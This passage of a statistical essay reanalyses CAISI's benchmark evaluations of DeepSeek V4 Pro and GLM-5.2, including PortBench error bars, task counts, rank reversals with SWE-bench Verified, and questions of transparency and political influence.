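| FrontierScience | Public | 72% | 74% | −2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 94% | 96% | −2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 92% | 97% | −5 |

Almost all of the lag comes from the three hardest benchmarks in the table, two of which are secret and one public. Both models score at least 72% on the other six, where the same difference in ability produces a smaller gap in percentage points. Nine benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of difficulty.

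One panel of CAISI's own chart of the disagreement shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. The other shows only the benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind US models. The 8-month and 2-month figures therefore come from different selections of tests, run by different organisations, so the chart does not compare secret benchmarks with public ones either.

DeepSeek's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is also weaker evidence than it appears. CAISI ran the model on only some of the tasks and used IRT to impute the score. This method estimates the difficulty of each missing task from other models' results and the model's ability from the tasks it attempted, then predicts how often it would succeed. CAISI does not state how many tasks DeepSeek attempted, or whether results from other benchmarks influenced the estimate of its ability. If they did, the poor results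 on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 lowered the cyber score, and treating all three as separate signs of a lag counts some evidence twice.

Even if only cyber results went into the estimate, the predicted outcomes add no information about DeepSeek. A score of 32% from 285 real attempts would have a standard error of 2.8 points. If CAISI ran only 60 of the tasks, the standard error would be about 6 points. CAISI published no error estimate for this score.

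### Five models on both suites

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed on 8 July and released on 17 July, covers another Chinese open-weight model. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI objected that GLM-5.2 scored significantly below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which it described as an "uncontaminated" software benchmark.

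An appendix gives the scores of five models with their errors. The table shows three of the benchmarks and each model's drop from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench.

| Model | PortBench | SWE-bench Verified | Drop (points) | SMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 9.5 | 95.0 ± 3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 3.0 | 98.7 ± 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 26.4 | 95.7 ± 1.3 |
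| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 29.8 | 95.7 ± 1.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 33.6 | 97.8 ± 1.0 |

The appendix does not label the ± values, but the bar charts of the same benchmarks label their error bars as standard errors. CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified has 489 tasks, which gives GPT-5.5 a standard error of √(0.81 × 0.19/489), or 1.8 points, matching the published value. The same formula reproduces the published values for the other three non-DeepSeek models, and for all four on CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI therefore appears to treat the tasks as a sample but to ignore any similarity between tasks from the same code repository.

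DeepSeek's published error on SWE-bench Verified is 2.8 points, but 489 tasks would give an error of 2.0. An error of 2.8 corresponds to about 250 tasks, so CAISI may have run DeepSeek on only half of the benchmark. The calculations below use 2.8, which accounts for the possible smaller sample if CAISI chose the tasks at random.

On other benchmarks the errors look too small. OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a score of 97.1% from one run per problem would have an error of 3.1 points. CAISI reports 1.2 points, which corresponds to 210 independent results, or seven runs per problem. ExploitBench asks models to exploit 41 browser vulnerabilities and awards up to 16 flags for each. CAISI's errors for this benchmark are what almost 2,000 independent outcomes would give, as if it had run every vulnerability three times and counted each flag separately. Flags for one vulnerability are steps towards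 the same exploit, so they are far from independent.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench in this report. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave its score as 24%. The setup may have changed, but a shift of almost three standard errors is what one would expect if the published error were too small.

### How many tasks PortBench could have

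CAISI has not disclosed the size of PortBench, but the errors put an upper limit on it. Let each task's score x lie between 0 and 1, with an average of p. Because x² is never larger than x in that range, the average of x² is at most p, and the variance is at most p − p² = p(1 − p). The squared standard error is the variance divided by the number of tasks n, so

n ≤ p(1 − p)/SE².

For DeepSeek, this gives a limit of 0.438 × 0.562/0.054², or about 84 tasks. The limit is 120 for GLM-5.2, 149 for Opus 4.8, and about 255 for both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. If every model ran the whole suite, the lowest limit applies, so PortBench has at most about 84 tasks.

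This inference assumes that CAISI calculated the errors from the spread of individual scores, treated as independent, and that DeepSeek ran every PortBench task. If CAISI allowed for groups of related tasks, such as one tool ported to several languages, the errors would be larger and the suite could exceed the limit. The second assumption is doubtful because CAISI appears to have used subsets for DeepSeek elsewhere. DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 have similar PortBench averages, but DeepSeek's error is 1.2 times as large, as it would be if DeepSeek had run about 70% as many tasks. If only DeepSeek ran a subset, the limit for the full suite rises to 120, the limit derived from GLM-5.2.

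The real number of tasks could be much smaller. Only all-or-nothing scores reach the maximum variance, and PortBench gives partial credit. If Opus 4.8's scores had a standard deviation of 25 points between tasks, its standard error of 4.0 would imply about 39 tasks. If repeated runs were counted as separate results, the number of distinct tasks would be smaller still.

### The two reversals

PortBench and SWE-bench Verified rank eight of the ten pairs of models in the same order. Spearman's coefficient is 0.80, which is not significant for five models, and Kendall's is 0.60. For the top three models, Spearman's coefficient falls to 0.50, and three of the six possible orders would give a value at least that high. The two benchmarks differ on only one neighbouring pair among these three, so the lower coefficient adds no information beyond the comparison of those two models.

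The May report gives scores for two older or smaller models under the same scaffold and token budgets. Opus 4.6 scored 60% and 79%, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 41% and 73%. Including these models raises Spearman's coefficient from 0.80 to 0.93, but the same two pairs remain reversed.

DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 swap order between the two suites, but this reversal could easily be noise. DeepSeek leads by 2.1 points on PortBench (standard error 7.0) and trails by 1.7 points on SWE-bench Verified (standard error 3.4). The difference between the two gaps is 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from −12 to +19. The scores are too imprecise to establish which model is better on either suite, or whether the suites agree about the pair.

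GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 17.3 points on PortBench (standard error 4.8) but trails it by 6.1 on SWE-bench Verified (standard error 2.3). Each gap is significant on its own (p = 0.0003 and p = 0.009). The gap shifts by 23.4 points between the suites (4.4 standard errors), or by 1.29 in log-odds (4.5 standard errors). Noise is very unlikely to explain a shift that large.

The evidence that the two models change places is somewhat weaker. A reversal requires both gaps to be real, so its p-value is the larger of the two, 0.009. For a reader who searched all ten pairs for reversals, this is above Holm's first threshold of 0.005, so the reversal is not significant. Per-task results could settle the question. If the two models' outcomes correlate at 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified, the error of that gap falls from 2.3 to 1.7 points and the reversal easily meets the threshold. But the benchmark's tasks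 come from only 12 repositories. If their similarity increased the error by a factor of 1.8, the highest that the earlier reanalysis found for nearly all submissions, the unpaired gap would not be significant even without Holm's correction.

### Does DeepSeek stand out?

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 34.2 points on PortBench but only 7.4 on SWE-bench Verified. These gaps differ by 26.8 points (standard error 6.9, 95% interval 13 to 40). In log-odds, the difference is 1.09 (standard error 0.32), so GPT-5.5's odds of success relative to DeepSeek's are about three times as high on PortBench as on SWE-bench Verified. Both differences remain significant after Holm's correction for ten pairs. Even without the correction, the log-odds difference would lose significance only if its standard error were 1.7 times as large.

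This apparently strong evidence that DeepSeek does unusually badly on unseen software tasks depends on which model DeepSeek is compared with. In the table, a positive difference means that the other model's lead over DeepSeek is larger on PortBench, and the ± values are standard errors.

| Compared with DeepSeek | Lead on PortBench (points) | Lead on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Difference in gaps (points) | Difference in gaps (log-odds) |
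|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 7.4 | 26.8 ± 6.9 | 1.09 ± 0.32 |
| Mythos Preview | 36.3 | 16.0 | 20.3 ± 6.7 | 0.51 ± 0.34 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16.9 | 13.5 | 3.4 ± 7.4 | −0.20 ± 0.34 |
| GLM-5.2 | −2.1 | 1.7 | −3.8 ± 7.8 | −0.18 ± 0.34 |

Opus 4.8 leads DeepSeek by nearly the same amount on both suites. Mythos Preview's lead differs significantly between the suites in percentage points but not in log-odds, so the difference may only reflect the compression of scores near the top of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, scores almost the same as DeepSeek on both suites.

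An evaluator who suspected DeepSeek in advance would compare its drop with the average drop of the other four models. DeepSeek's drop is 11.7 points larger, with a standard error of 6.4 and a p-value of 0.07. On the log-odds scale, the difference is 0.31, about one standard error. A shortfall specific to DeepSeek is possible, but these data do not establish one.

GPT-5.5 is the exception. Its drop is 21.8 points smaller than the average drop of the other four models, with a standard error of 3.9, and the difference is similarly clear in log-odds. Either GPT-5.5 is unusually good at PortBench, or something lowers its SWE-bench Verified score or raises the others'. Relative scores cannot distinguish these possibilities.

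CAISI's objection to Z.ai's claim holds up better because it relies only on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.6 by about 18 points. CAISI did not publish a standard error for Opus 4.6, but if it is about 4 points, as it is for Opus 4.8, which scored nearly the same, the gap is about three times the standard error of the difference. That supports a claim about porting software. It is weaker evidence about coding in general, because GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.6 by less than 4 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is well within chance error.

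### A negative correlation with a mathematics test

A saturated benchmark can produce a misleading correlation. The same five models all score between 95.0% and 98.7% on SMT 2025, a set of 58 problems from the Stanford Math Tournament. Spearman's coefficient between SMT 2025 and PortBench is −0.36, which, taken at face value, suggests that models better at porting software tend to be worse at mathematics.

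Mythos Preview is largely responsible for the coefficient of −0.36, since it ranks first on PortBench and last on SMT 2025. Its SMT 2025 score of 95.0%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, corresponds to 38 correct answers out of about 40. Two more correct answers would put it first on that test and change the coefficient to +0.67. The highest and lowest scores on SMT 2025 differ by 3.7 points, about one standard error.

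The prompt may matter as much. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests and reports that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GPT-5.5's and DeepSeek's mathematics scores match those in the May report, which came out before GLM-5.2, so CAISI probably used the prompt only for GLM-5.2. Subtracting 5 points from GLM-5.2's score would move it from second place to last and change the coefficient from −0.36 to +0.36.

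### Can outsiders trust a result they cannot rerun?

Anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and rerun the public benchmarks on them, but only CAISI can run PortBench. A developer that disputes its model's PortBench score therefore has no way to show that the test is at fault.

CAISI's main safeguard is its commitment to an overall set of benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek's results. An evaluator who chose benchmarks afterwards could report a large deficit by using only the first three rows of the nine-benchmark table, or a small lead by using only the last four. The commitment does not cover how CAISI designed PortBench or which results appear in a chart. The evaluation page cites no dated public record of the commitment, and the July report does not restate it. By then CAISI had added ExploitBench, and ARC-AGI-2 no longer appeared among the benchmarks.

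CAISI also reproduced the developers' scores on GPQA Diamond for both models, and on a mathematics test for GLM-5.2. These checks make it unlikely that a faulty installation weakened the Chinese models. They provide less evidence about whether CAISI's agent scaffold suits the models, because neither test requires an agent.

Critics have reason to ask for more evidence, since CAISI's results serve a political purpose. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced an earlier evaluation, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the White House's influence over the centre has grown since then. Former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and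 critics feared that the centre might alter or mute its findings. The reported change came after both evaluations, and none of this shows that the PortBench scores are wrong, but it makes a promise of impartiality less convincing without evidence that others can check.

In May, CAISI said it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench and explain its IRT method more fully. The July report describes PortBench in two sentences and adds a one-page appendix on IRT, and CAISI does not appear to have published a longer account of either since. The joint report on Kimi K3, a third Chinese model, did not use PortBench and estimated the model's cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. In August, Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick about the centre's lack of permanent leadership and its failure to keep publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November, according to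 the Associated Press, the centre had been renamed CAISSI and had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, it did release a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Other evaluators' results offer a partial check on CAISI's estimate. UK AISI and CAISI report that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average in the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. This is evidence of a large deficit in cyber tasks, but not of a particular number of months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is closer to CAISI's 8 months than to the 2 months implied by DeepSeek's figures. But it compares later models, after the United States had tightened China's access to chips, so it cannot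 confirm CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What could explain the disagreement

The clearest disagreement between PortBench and SWE-bench Verified concerns GPT-5.5, and at least five explanations fit the published scores.

The other models may have benefited more from exposure to the public tasks, though OpenAI's audit found signs of this exposure in its own GPT-5.2 too. Agents can also look up answers during a test. NIST says CAISI once ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install software, which meant they could also find newer versions of the code with the bugs already fixed. CAISI does not state whether the 2026 runs allowed this.

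Flawed tasks could account for the public half of the reversal, Opus 4.8's 6.1-point lead over GPT-5.5. That lead amounts to about 30 tasks, and OpenAI's audit found about 82 flawed. A model that passed every sound task and no flawed ones would score 83.6%. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both score higher than that, so they must pass some flawed tasks, while GPT-5.5 scores lower. If Opus 4.8 passed about 30 more flawed tasks than GPT-5.5, the two would be about equal on the rest.

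The suites also test different work and score it differently. SWE-bench Verified tasks are small repairs to established projects such as Django and matplotlib, whereas PortBench tasks require a complete program in another language. GPT-5.5's small error on PortBench suggests that it earns partial credit on many tasks. With 84 tasks, that error implies a standard deviation of about 24 points across its task scores, compared with 41 if every task were all or nothing. The errors on SWE-bench Verified match all-or-nothing scoring, so a nearly correct repair there earns no credit.

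CAISI's setup could favour some models on one suite. It used the same simple scaffold throughout but allowed twice as many weighted tokens per task on PortBench as on SWE-bench Verified. A model that reasons at length would lose more from the tighter limit on SWE-bench Verified. Readers could check for this effect if CAISI published how often each model ran out of tokens.

PortBench may also be less secret from some developers than from others. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so these tests never sent the tasks to Z.ai or DeepSeek. It ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, which had to receive the text of every task. There is no evidence that either company kept the tasks or trained on them, and Opus 4.8's large drop does not suggest that Anthropic did. But the scores alone cannot rule this out for GPT-5.5.
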